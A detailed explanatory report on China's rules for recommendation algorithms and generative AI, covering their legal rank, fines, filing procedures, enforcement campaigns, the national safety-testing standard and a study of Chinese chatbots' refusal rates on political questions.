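# China's rules on algorithms and generative AI, and the State Council plan behind them

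## Where the rules sit in Chinese law, and what the 2017 plan called for

China regulates recommendation algorithms and generative AI mainly through four sets of rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, led the work on all four and issued them jointly with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Public Security and, in three cases, other government bodies. The algorithm provisions cover services that use algorithms to select or rank what a user sees. They took effect on 1 March 2022, and the State Administration for Market Regulation was also an issuer. The deep synthesis provisions cover services that generate or alter text, images, sound or video by algorithm, and took effect on 10 January 2023. The generative AI measures apply to services such as public chatbots and took effect on 15 August 2023. Their additional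 issuers were the National Development and Reform Commission, the education and science ministries, and the National Radio and Television Administration. The labelling measures, which cover the marking of AI-generated content, took effect on 1 September 2025, and the broadcasting regulator was again an issuer.

None of the four rules is a law in the strict sense, because the legislature did not pass any of them. For a company, this mostly affects the fines it could face. In November 2026, China still had no national AI law.

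### The ranks of law

The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) sets out how China's legal rules rank. Laws rank below the constitution, and only the National People's Congress (the legislature) and its Standing Committee can pass them. Only laws can govern certain subjects, including crimes and their punishment, limits on personal freedom and the basic civil system. The State Council's administrative regulations rank below laws. The State Council, China's cabinet, heads the ministries and can make regulations to carry out a law or to exercise its own administrative powers under the constitution. The premier signs these regulations.

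Departmental rules rank below both. A ministry or similar body makes them within its own field. Its leadership decides on the text at a meeting, and its head signs the order publishing it. Below these rules are many notices, opinions and guidelines, which Chinese lawyers collectively call normative documents. Agencies can issue them without following the rule-making procedure.

A department cannot use a departmental rule to add to anyone's obligations unless the rule has a basis in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. Where a subject falls within the fields of several departments, they must either ask the State Council for a regulation or make a joint rule, which is why the AI rules have so many issuers.

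The three earlier texts were issued as numbered joint orders, but the labelling measures were attached to a notice, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于印发《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》的通知* (2025), number 2 of that year, in which the four bodies told their provincial offices to carry the measures out. A departmental rule needs an order signed by the head of the department, so by form the labelling measures are a normative document, even though they share the title "measures" with the generative AI rules. They cite the Cybersecurity Law and the three earlier sets of rules as their basis and contain no fine of their own, so anyone who breaks them faces whatever penalties those higher texts provide. A duty found only in the labelling measures therefore has a weaker legal basis than one that repeats the deep synthesis provisions, though few companies are likely to challenge their own regulator on this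 point.

### A party office that makes state rules

The CAC fits this scheme awkwardly because it is both a party office and a state office. According to Lingua Sinica's *Cyberspace Administration of China*, it began in May 2011 as the State Internet Information Office and now serves as the executive arm of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Communist Party body that Xi Jinping chairs. It has acted in both capacities on the Cybersecurity Law. NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* lists the party commission's office as a principal drafter, alongside a body of the Standing Committee. Under Article 9, the state cyberspace authorities coordinate and supervise cybersecurity work.

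A single sentence in the State Council's *Notice Concerning Empowering the Cyberspace Administration of China* (2014) made the agency responsible for managing internet content nationwide, including supervision and law enforcement. The notice does not mention making rules. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 then consolidated the arrangement, as The Diplomat's *In a League of Its Own* (2023) explains.

Article 91 of the Legislation Law gives the power to make departmental rules to ministries and commissions, administrative authorities directly under the State Council, and bodies that a law designates. The CAC is not a ministry, so its rule-making power presumably rests on one of the other categories, read together with the 2014 notice. The question matters less when the CAC issues rules jointly with ministries.

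Formal rank is a poor guide to the CAC's power in practice. In July 2021, two days after the ride-hailing company DiDi raised US$4.4 billion in New York, the CAC opened a cybersecurity review of the company and suspended new user registrations during the review. *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) opens with this case. It was published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy.

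### What rank does to fines

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress' *Administrative Penalty Law of China* (2021) ties the power to create penalties to rank:

| Rank | Who makes it | Penalties it can create |
|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Any administrative penalty, including detention |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Any except limits on personal freedom |
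| Departmental rule | Ministries and similar bodies | Warnings, public criticism and capped fines, where no law or administrative regulation yet exists |
| Normative document | Any agency | None |

If a law or administrative regulation already punishes some conduct, a departmental rule can add details, but only within the types and amounts of penalty that the law or regulation sets.

*国务院关于进一步贯彻实施《中华人民共和国行政处罚法》的通知* (2021), a State Council notice issued on 15 November on carrying out the revised penalty law, caps the fines a department can set without a higher law behind it. The limit is 100,000 yuan (about US$14,300), and a fine can never exceed what laws or administrative regulations impose for similar conduct. The limit rises to 200,000 yuan where people's lives and health or financial security are at stake and harm has followed. Anything larger needs the State Council's approval. The State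 Council also treated such fines as a stopgap for urgent cases. If a fine proves worth keeping and needs a firmer basis, the department should ask for a law or an administrative regulation.

The CAC and its partners adopted the algorithm provisions about six weeks later, with fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The maximum fine is trivial for a platform with hundreds of millions of users, but it is exactly at the cap, and the agencies could not have set it much higher on their own authority.

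The generative AI measures, by contrast, set no fine of their own. They refer instead to the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and other higher-ranking legislation. Where those contain no applicable provision, the authorities can only warn, criticise, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. The financial penalties a generative AI company faces therefore depend largely on the higher-ranking laws, the most important of which has just changed.

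The Standing Committee amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, has translated the full text as *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026). Article 61 covers basic security duties, such as keeping network logs for six months and having an emergency plan. An ordinary network operator that neglects them now risks a fine of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan at first, and 50,000 to 500,000 yuan if it refuses to correct the problem or if harm results. The fine is 500,000 to 2 million yuan for severe consequences, such as a large data leak, and 2 million to 10 million yuan for exceptionally severe ones.

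The Library of Congress' *China* (2026) lists the maximum fine under the old text as 100,000 yuan for an ordinary operator and 1 million for an operator of critical infrastructure. It lists the new maximum as 10 million for critical infrastructure and 2 million for everyone else. The wording of the law's article is less clear, because the paragraph with the two highest bands covers failures by both groups and includes a breakdown of critical infrastructure only as an example of what counts as exceptionally severe.

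Article 69 is closer to the daily business of a content service, since it applies when an operator fails to stop, delete or keep records of information that laws or administrative regulations prohibit. The fine starts at 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, rises to as much as 2 million if the operator refuses to comply or the case is serious, and reaches 10 million if the impact is exceptionally severe. In those exceptionally severe cases, the authorities must also order a further sanction, which can be suspension, closure of the app or website, or loss of the business licence. Responsible managers can be personally fined up to 1 million yuan. The top corporate fine is a hundred times the maximum in the algorithm provisions.

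The amendment also gave the law its first article on AI. Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, algorithms, training data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening "risk monitoring and assessment as well as security supervision". The article places no duty on any company, and the law's chapter on liability does not mention it. Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) nonetheless links the change to a shift towards sector-specific regulation.

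Some Chinese scholars see more significance in Article 20. In an article translated in Cowhig (2026), *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*, Zou Xuegeng of the China University of Political Science and Law argues that Article 20 confirms in statute a principle that the deep synthesis provisions and the generative AI measures had already established, which is that development and security have equal weight. That describes the principle fairly, but Article 20 did not write the filing and testing duties in those rules into statute.

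### The 2017 plan's legal goals

Long before any of this, the State Council had set itself a timetable for AI law. China's State Council's *Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the 2017 plan for short, bears the date 8 July 2017, and its best-known aim is for China to lead the world in AI by 2030. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) dates its release to 20 July. Alongside targets for research and industry, the plan has a legal goal for each of its three stages, which *China's Normative Systems for Responsible AI* sets out as follows:

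- By 2020, first steps on ethical norms and policies for AI, and on legislation in related fields.
- By 2025, first steps towards AI laws and regulations, ethical norms and a policy framework, plus the ability to assess and govern AI's security risks.
- By 2030, a more complete system of AI laws and regulations, ethical norms and policies.

The plan also called for research on civil and criminal liability when an AI application causes harm, the protection of privacy and property, and the secure use of information. The State Council wanted a system for tracing what had gone wrong and holding someone accountable. It also wanted to clarify who or what counts as a legal subject where AI is involved, and with which rights and duties. It called for faster work on safety legislation for self-driving vehicles and service robots in particular.

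The plan is a policy document that the State Council issued by notice. It directs ministries and local governments but creates no duties for companies.

The wording of the 2017 plan's goal of "laws and regulations" doesn't settle whether departmental rules would count towards it. Chinese statutes usually distinguish between laws, regulations and rules. The Administrative Penalty Law, for example, lists all three as possible sources of penalties. In that usage, "laws and regulations" means texts from the legislature or the State Council, so departmental rules would not count. But officials also use the phrase loosely for legal texts in general.

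Ministries have less room to act on liability, because only laws can set the basic civil system and departmental rules cannot change it. Courts have started to address the gap using existing law. On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court published opinions on how judges should decide AI disputes, including those about face-swapping and voice cloning, according to Zou in Cowhig's translation.

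### The missing AI law

A national AI law first appeared on the government's agenda in 2023. The list of bills attached to the State Council's legislative plan for that year, *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023), begins with 17 bills that the State Council intended to submit to the Standing Committee. The draft AI law is in the longer list that follows, of bills in preparation. It stayed in the 2024 plan but is not in the 2025 plan.

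An AI law is still absent from the State Council's legislative plan of 11 May 2026, translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). The plan has 14 bills for submission and another 28 in preparation. The radio and television law and the pharmacists' law are still in preparation after three years, which suggests that a place on the preparation list was never a strong sign that a law was close.

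The preface to the 2026 plan nevertheless promises to accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence" and legislation on data, computing power and algorithms. The plan also includes a revision of the Measures for the Administration of Internet Information Services, which the CAC is drafting with the industry and public security ministries. The Measures are an administrative regulation, one rank above the algorithm provisions, and their revision may matter sooner than an AI law.

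Officials repeated the promise in slightly stronger terms as the year went on. Xinhua's *Minister* (2026) reported that the justice minister, He Rong, spoke in March of speeding up research on AI legislation. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, said China would speed up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation and build the main framework of a legal system for AI. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported the statement and noted that no unified national AI law existed yet. Wang gave no date in the remarks Caixin carried. The Ministry of Justice, not Wang's commission, is responsible for planning legislation and for drafting bills or organising their drafting, and "comprehensive legislation" could mean several texts as easily as one.

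### Narrow rules or one statute

Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Dai Xin of Peking University defend China's approach of issuing targeted rules before a general AI law. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) excerpts an interview with them without showing which of them said what. They argue that a general law written now would be too vague to help, because industries use AI in very different ways and with very different risks. Targeted rules, they say, solve concrete problems, while court cases, local legislation and pilot schemes produce experience that a later national law can draw on.

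Speed is another argument for their side. The CAC published its draft of the generative AI measures in April 2023, and the final version was in force by mid-August. A bill before the Standing Committee normally goes through three rounds of deliberation, and the public gets at least 30 days to comment.

In August 2023 a team led by Zhou Hui, also of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, released a model AI law as a reference for legislators. DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) collects reactions to it, including an analysis by Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety. The model law's main tool is a "negative list" of AI activities that would need a government permit before development or release. Developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that other products build on, would also need a yearly social responsibility report from an independent body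 with mostly external members. Other articles require human control over AI, even when it operates autonomously.

The best argument for a statute is probably that the CAC could not have set up the negative list on its own, because China's Administrative Licensing Law bars ministries from creating new types of permit by departmental rule. Departmental rules also cannot create new principles of civil liability or, without special approval, set fines large enough to matter to a large company.

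Jason Zhou's main reservation is that everything depends on what goes on the list, and the draft does not explain how officials would draw it up. Zhi and Dai warn about similar vagueness, but the two sides differ mostly on timing. Zhi and Dai also want the mechanisms for algorithm registration, transparency and security assessment raised to higher-level legislation when the time is right, to give them more authority and make them easier to enforce. They include this among their priorities for the next three to five years.

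China's experience with its personal information law gives some reason for patience, though citizens waited sixteen years for that law. In 2005 another team of scholars drafted a personal information law at the request of a government office, and the effort then stalled for years. By the time officials resumed it in the late 2010s, technology and law had both changed, and DigiChina's editor, Graham Webster, notes that little of the 2005 draft is visible in the law that took effect in 2021.

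## How the 2022 rules govern recommendation algorithms

The algorithm provisions cover more than the word "recommendation" suggests. They apply to internet information services in mainland China that use any of five types of algorithm, or similar ones, to provide information to users. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) translates the list in Article 2, which covers these everyday cases:

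- **Generative or synthetic:** a face-swapping filter in a video app.
- **Personalised recommendation:** the feed on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok.
- **Ranking and selection:** the list of trending searches on Weibo, a microblogging site.
- **Search filtering:** a page of results from the search engine Baidu.
- **Dispatching and decision-making:** the system that assigns orders to food-delivery riders.

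### What providers must do

Articles 6 to 14 mostly concern content. Under Article 6, providers must "uphold mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", a party phrase for uplifting content. The provisions define neither term, though Article 1 lists socialist core values among the provisions' aims. Article 11 is more specific, requiring providers to show content that fits mainstream values on front pages and in trending searches, topic lists and pop-up windows, and to have staff who can intervene manually.

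Other articles in this group ban algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending and require providers to delete unlawful information and report it. Providers must also label any unlabeled synthetic content. A service that carries news needs a permit.

Article 14 forbids providers to manipulate trending lists or search rankings to influence public opinion or escape supervision, while Article 11 requires them to adjust trending lists in favour of content the state wants. The apparent contradiction is resolved if the aim is for the state, rather than the platforms, to decide which content is promoted.

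On Weibo, for example, media outlets were the source of 96% of the social and current-affairs topics in trending searches in 2024, according to its chief executive, Wang Gaofei. He gave the figure at a forum session that a CAC bureau hosted in March 2025 (Li Zhengwei and colleagues, 2025, *今天，我们需要什么样的互联网算法*). Outlets can tag their posts with labels such as "official response", and Weibo uses the tags to give original posts more prominence. The 96% is Weibo's own figure, and it doesn't show how much the provisions contributed to it.

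Articles 16 and 17 set out users' rights. Providers must tell users clearly that they use a recommendation algorithm and publish its basic principles, purpose and main mechanism. They must also offer either an option that does not target the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off. Users must be able to choose or delete the tags that a platform uses to target them, such as "new parent" or "football fan". Where an algorithm has a major effect on someone's rights or interests, the provider must give an explanation.

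Articles 18 to 21 protect particular groups:

- Providers may not push content to minors that could lead them to copy dangerous behaviour, or use algorithms to get them addicted.
- Services for older people must suit their needs and watch for fraud.
- Platforms that dispatch workers must protect their pay and rest, and design the algorithms for orders, pay and working time accordingly.
- Sellers may not use a shopper's preferences or buying habits to set unreasonably different prices. The Chinese nickname for this practice translates roughly as "killing the regulars", because loyal customers can end up paying more.

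The provisions' own fines, which are set at the maximum for departmental rules, apply to only some of these duties. A provider that has no off switch can be fined only if it refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious. For breaches of Article 11 and of all four group protections, Article 32 refers officials to other laws and rules. A delivery rider's protection therefore depends largely on existing labour law and other legislation.

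### What changed from the draft

The CAC released a draft on 27 August 2021, which DigiChina translated as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021). The final text, dated 31 December, differs in several places that matter to users and companies:

| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory or biased user tags | Banned | No specific ban |
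| Users' control over their tags | Choose, revise or delete | Choose or delete |
| Major effects on a user | User may demand an explanation and a remedy | Provider must explain and bear liability according to law |
| Varied feeds and clearer ranking rules | Required | Encouraged |
| Platforms favouring their own services | Banned by name | Covered only by a general ban on monopolistic conduct and improper competition |
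| Older users | No article | Article 19 |
| Fines | 5,000 to 30,000 yuan | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |

Removing the ban on discriminatory tags probably weakened the rules more than any other change. The final text still prohibits unfair pricing and lists fairness among its general principles, but it has no specific rule against sorting users by sex or home region and then, for example, showing them different job adverts.

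However, the final text is stronger than the draft on user rights in at least one respect. It adds fines for a missing off switch and drops the draft's fines for failing to promote mainstream content under Article 11.

### Taking a short-video app through filing

A company that launches a short-video app with a personalised feed must file the algorithm with the CAC if the service has "public opinion properties" or the capacity for social mobilization. The provisions don't define this public-opinion test. An app where strangers post videos and argue about the news almost certainly meets it, but a recipe app with a comment section is harder to classify.

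Officials seem to read the test broadly. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, write that in practice filing applies to all public-facing AI services. The CAC has a filing template for dispatching algorithms, whose link to public opinion is not obvious.

The company applies online, submitting its business licence, identity documents for its legal representative and the person responsible for the algorithm, and a letter of commitment. It then describes the product, including how users reach each algorithmic function, how many people use the app each month, and what controls it offers for personalisation and for young users.

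The central document is a self-assessment report, and the CAC provides a separate template for each type of algorithm. In a report on a personalised feed, the company has to cover risk reduction, user rights, content management and the diversity of its recommendations.

In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, Sheehan and Du (2022) worked out more of the requirements from screenshots in the register's user manual. Companies must name each training dataset and give its source. They must also state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. Sheehan and Du concluded that companies apparently do not have to hand over their code, although some observers had thought they did.

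Article 24 gives the company 10 working days after the service starts to file. If the papers are complete, the authorities have 30 working days to accept the filing, issue a number and publish an entry. If anything is missing, they must refuse within the same period and explain why. Once the filing is accepted, the company must display the number prominently in its app, with a link to the public entry, and report any later change within 10 working days. Article 27 also requires it to carry out a security assessment.

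The public sees very little of this, and the datasets and self-assessment report stay with the regulator. The CAC published the first 30 entries in August 2022, and most were a single page with six short answers. In its entry, Weibo describes its trending list as the sum of search, discussion and dissemination popularity, multiplied by an "interaction rate coefficient". Sheehan and Du point out that an outsider could more or less have guessed that.

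### Filing as a condition of entry

On paper, the 10-day rule lets a company launch first and file the following week. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk who interviewed several Chinese lawyers in 2024, takes this as a sign that the drafters intended a simple registration after launch. Bit Wise's article, *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, describes ordinary algorithm filing as relatively easy and largely a formality, unlike the later generative AI filing.

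Pi and colleagues, by contrast, call filing a prerequisite for market access and write that deployment without a filing number is illegal. This overstates what Article 24 requires of recommendation feeds. Their description covers both algorithm filing and the stricter procedure for generative AI, and it fits the generative AI procedure better.

Some app stores have closed much of the gap, though, by asking for a filing number before they list a new app. The authorities can take 30 working days to issue one, so a company that relies on those stores has to file at least several weeks before launch. Shenzhen also gives companies a financial reason to file, offering up to 1 million yuan per registered algorithm, ten times the highest fine in the provisions.

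### What the register shows

Pi and colleagues compared the Chinese register with the British government's register of the algorithms it uses. They read the rules, templates and guidance for each, then analysed the published entries. The Chinese entries took some manual work because the CAC releases them in batches of Word documents, with no searchable database.

By November 2025 the Chinese register held 5,822 entries from 3,787 companies and other entities. Tencent had the most, with 33, followed by ByteDance, Douyin's owner, with 23. About 76% of the entities had only one entry. Pi and colleagues conclude that most are small, which is plausible, although a large firm with one filed product would also have only one entry.

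The ordinary algorithm register began with recommendation feeds but now consists mostly of generative AI. Services that offer generative AI directly to users make up 67.3% of entries, and companies that supply it to other businesses make up another 20%. All other types of algorithm together account for roughly 740 entries. The separate generative AI filing has its own totals.

Pi and colleagues see the register mainly as a way for the state to control market entry and gather information. Officials can see who is building what, spot trends and add new requirements to the existing system. Outsiders can learn something from the totals but little from single entries. The British register, by contrast, publishes far more about each system, but nobody checks the entries and an agency that fails to register faces no formal penalty.

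It is much less clear whether Chinese officials can check what companies file. Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully verify such detailed submissions, but their evidence came from public documents, so they could not observe how the checks work. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance employees had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their technology to CAC officials. Sheehan and Du still think the register was a sensible start, because the CAC can use it to learn what it doesn't know and as a basis for demanding more.

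### Campaigns and penalties

Much of the visible enforcement has come through campaigns, in which the CAC picks a set of problems and gives platforms a deadline. It ran its first campaign on algorithms in 2022. DigiChina's *Notice on Conducting the ‘Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms’ Special Action* shows that inspectors were to focus on large platforms with influence over public opinion.

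A second campaign began in November 2024. The CAC and the three other agencies behind the provisions wanted to tackle problems including repetitive feeds that create "information cocoons", manipulated trending lists, harm to delivery workers and price discrimination against regular customers (TechNode, 2024). According to The Standard's *China launches campaign to enhance governance over algorithm issues*, companies had until 31 December to examine and correct themselves, officials would verify the results in January, and a deeper assessment would finish by 14 February 2025.

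The agencies also issued a checklist, which gave companies more specific guidance than the articles themselves. Its items on information cocoons covered users' choice of interests, the management of user tags, protection of personal information and whether measures against addiction worked, according to *“清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考* by Cai Ming of the law firm Guantao.

Douyin published an explanation of its algorithm in March 2025. It later added a feature for assessing content preferences, Dou (2025) reported in *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms*. The food-delivery company Meituan announced measures against rider fatigue and more openness about how it allocates orders. It also planned to phase out deductions for late deliveries by the end of 2025, according to Wang Xiaowei (2025) in *平台算法从“黑箱”走向透明*. These are mostly the companies' own accounts, and they don't establish that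 feeds became more varied or riders safer.

MLex's *Chinese regulator to escalate oversight of online recommendation algorithms* (2025) reported in May that the CAC saw some results but also continuing problems, including features that worked poorly and low-quality recommended content.

In September 2025 the Beijing cyberspace authority, under the CAC's guidance, penalised Weibo and the short-video platform Kuaishou because celebrity gossip had flooded their trending lists. *Platforms punished for lack of oversight* (Luo and Li, 2025) reports warnings, orders to correct the problem and action against the people responsible, but no fine. The Kuaishou notice, in gmt8press' *The Cyberspace Administration Department lawfully investigates and handles the case* (2025), cites the CAC's rules on the online content ecosystem as its main legal basis. As Article 32 suggests, even a case about a ranking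 algorithm's output need not rest on the algorithm provisions.

Pressure for openness continued in 2026. In June, seven government departments called for more transparent platform algorithms, as Yicai reported in *七部门：推动平台算法透明化 规范“内卷式”竞争* (2026).

### Do the off switches work?

There seems to be no published study of how many people in China turn recommendations off, and no systematic audit of how their feeds change when they do. The best available evidence is an informal trial by Xiong Jie, an IT professional who tried the switches on the question-and-answer site Zhihu and the shopping site Taobao in the week the provisions took effect. CSIS's *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off* translates his March 2022 article about the trial.

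Xiong struggled to find the switches for turning off personalisation in several major apps. After he turned it off on Zhihu, the app's "Select" page showed at most three new items a day, along with old answers and duplicates, and nothing from Zhihu's own list of popular topics. Xiong suspected that the company was deliberately making the unpersonalised version dull, and suggested that regulators require consent before personalisation starts. His trial can't establish Zhihu's motive, and the app may have changed since, but it shows how a platform could offer the switch and still discourage people from using it.

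Some companies still offered no way to turn off personalised adverts in 2026. Xinhua's *China cracks down on apps for infringement of personal information* (2026) reports that, in a campaign that began in April, authorities told more than 1,000 companies and institutions to correct faults, including this one. Xinhua gives no separate count for this fault, and the inspections concerned personal information, so they are weak evidence about the switches on video feeds.

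## What a generative AI service must do before and after release

A chatbot produces its own text, whereas a recommendation feed ranks what other people have posted. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) make the company that runs a chatbot responsible for the text it produces. The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. A company that offers its model through a programming interface also counts as a provider.

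Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. This exempts a bank whose staff draft memos with an in-house chatbot, or a laboratory that trains a model and never releases it. The measures apply to foreign services that serve the public in China, and under Article 20 the CAC can have other agencies block those that don't comply.

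### The main duties

Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold core socialist values. It bans incitement to subvert state power, harm to the nation's image, separatism, extremism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and "fake and harmful information", among other things. Providers must also respect intellectual property, privacy and reputation, and work to prevent discrimination.

Under Article 7, providers must use training data and underlying models from lawful sources. They need a person's consent or another legal ground to use personal information, and they must take "effective measures" to make training data more accurate, objective and diverse.

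Article 9 holds providers responsible as "producers of online information content", a category from the CAC's 2019 rules on online content. The category fits awkwardly, as Sun and Zeng (2023) point out in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*. It covers people who create or publish content, whereas a chatbot's output starts with a user's prompt. Providers must sign service agreements with registered users, but Sun and Zeng don't think a provider can use these agreements to pass on all of its liability.

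A provider that discovers illegal output must stop and remove it, correct the model by further training or similar means, and report the matter to the authorities (Article 14). Providers must also label images and video (Article 12).

Article 17 requires a security assessment and algorithm filing for services that meet the public-opinion test. The only filing it mentions is the one the earlier algorithm provisions created, but the CAC also runs a separate, more demanding generative AI filing under the same measures.

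### What changed from the April draft

The CAC published a draft on 11 April 2023, which Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Most of the changes made in the three months that followed favoured companies:

| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | No exemption for research or internal use | Both exempt |
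| Accuracy of output | Must be "true and accurate" | Effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Effective measures to improve them |
| Responsibility for output | Producer of the generated content | Producer of online information content, with a user agreement |
| Illegal output | Prevent a repeat within three months | Stop, remove, correct and report, with no fixed deadline for retraining |
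| Assessment and filing | All public services, before launch | Services that meet the public-opinion test |
| Users' real names | Required | No article |
| Profiling of users | Banned | No ban |
| Fines in the measures | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases | None |

The change on accuracy probably mattered most, since language models produce false statements and no provider could have guaranteed true output. In their *Comparative analysis* of the two versions, Cai and Zhu (2023) link the change to criticism of the draft. Sun and Zeng think comments from companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime helped shape the final text.

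Some of the changes soften the draft less than they seem to. The draft based its real-name duty on the Cybersecurity Law, which still applies. The new exemption may be more of a clarification, because the draft's Chinese wording can be read as covering only products offered to the public. Other changes are stricter. The duty to report illegal output to the authorities is new, and Sun and Zeng consider the inspection article stricter because providers must now give inspectors data and technical help, while the draft asked only for information such as descriptions of the data.

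### Taking a chatbot through filing

Suppose a company in Chengdu has trained a text chatbot that answers questions in Chinese and English, including some about news and history. The chatbot almost certainly meets the public-opinion test, so the company applies through its local cyberspace office.

The detailed requirements are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET has translated it (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted it. Its predecessor was TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards.

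The standard lists 31 risks in five groups, and sets minimum numbers of keywords and test questions for them:

| Group | Risks | Examples | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, harm to the national image, obscenity | 200 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, gender, regional origin | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | No minimum | 20 |
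| Violations of others' rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy | No minimum | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Gross errors in medical information | No minimum | 20 |

The company begins with its training data. Before collecting from a website or dataset, it checks a random sample, and it must not collect from that source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which covers the first four groups of risks. It checks again after collection, then filters all the data and tests the result. Staff read at least 4,000 randomly chosen texts, and 96% must pass. Software checks at least 10% of the data, and 98% of that portion must pass. If the company uses foreign data, it must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard gives no ratio.

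The company next compiles a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates weekly. The minimums in the table account for only 2,500 of them, so the company has a lot of freedom in choosing the rest. Under the standard, keywords are one way to filter training data and spot forbidden requests from users.

The company also writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and updates them monthly. Staff put at least 1,000 of these to the chatbot and judge the answers by hand, and software judges the answers to a sample of at least the same size. At least 90% of the answers must be free of every listed risk, measured before any filter removes bad answers.

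A chatbot could do well on that test by refusing to answer anything difficult, so the standard sets a minimum refusal rate for some questions and a maximum for others. The company builds two more banks of at least 500 questions each and samples at least 300 from each. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the questions from the first bank, which covers the political and discrimination risks. It may refuse no more than 5% of those from the second, or 15 questions out of 300. The second bank must include questions on China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as on gender, age and health. For a specialised chatbot, such as one that gives tax advice, the company can leave out topics the chatbot doesn't deal with, but the chatbot must then refuse questions on them.

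It is unclear how binding these requirements are. "GB/T" marks a recommended standard. The 5% limit on data sources and the 90% pass rate are in its main text, but most of the other numbers are in an appendix "for reference". CSET's editors doubt that officials can enforce the more demanding parts, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete. But the standard's introduction lists support for filing and registration as one of its purposes, so a company that wants a filing number has a reason to meet the standard.

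The more serious weakness is that the company writes its own test questions. It could get a high pass rate by choosing easy ones, so the value of the results depends heavily on whether officials also run their own tests. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) quotes a Carnegie Endowment report that describes specialised CAC teams that audited models with a strong focus on politically sensitive questions.

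### Filing, registration and the totals

A second company that builds a travel app on the Chengdu model registers the app with the local cyberspace office instead of repeating all this. The same applies to any application that calls a filed model, through a programming interface or otherwise. Both companies must display the model's name and its filing or launch number prominently or on the product's details page.

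By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 applications had completed registration, according to the CAC's notice of 20 November. September and October accounted for 133 of the filings and 224 of the registrations. A year earlier the totals were 611 and 306, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, so filings have doubled and registrations have tripled. The notice has no figures for rejected or withdrawn submissions, so it is hard to judge how difficult filing is.

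### Checks after release

On 30 April 2026, the CAC announced a four-month campaign that mostly concerned disinformation and low-grade AI content. Officials were also to check whether large models had met the registration requirements, how their safety reviews worked and whether their training data was secure, as Xinhua reported in *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026).

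A 2025 campaign illustrates what such checks can lead to. According to a CAC account quoted by Pan and Xu, the AI company Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and the security company 360 improved its blocking of politically sensitive and pornographic content.

### Do the rules make models refuse political questions?

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the topics from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages, and in most cases asked each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The foreign models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

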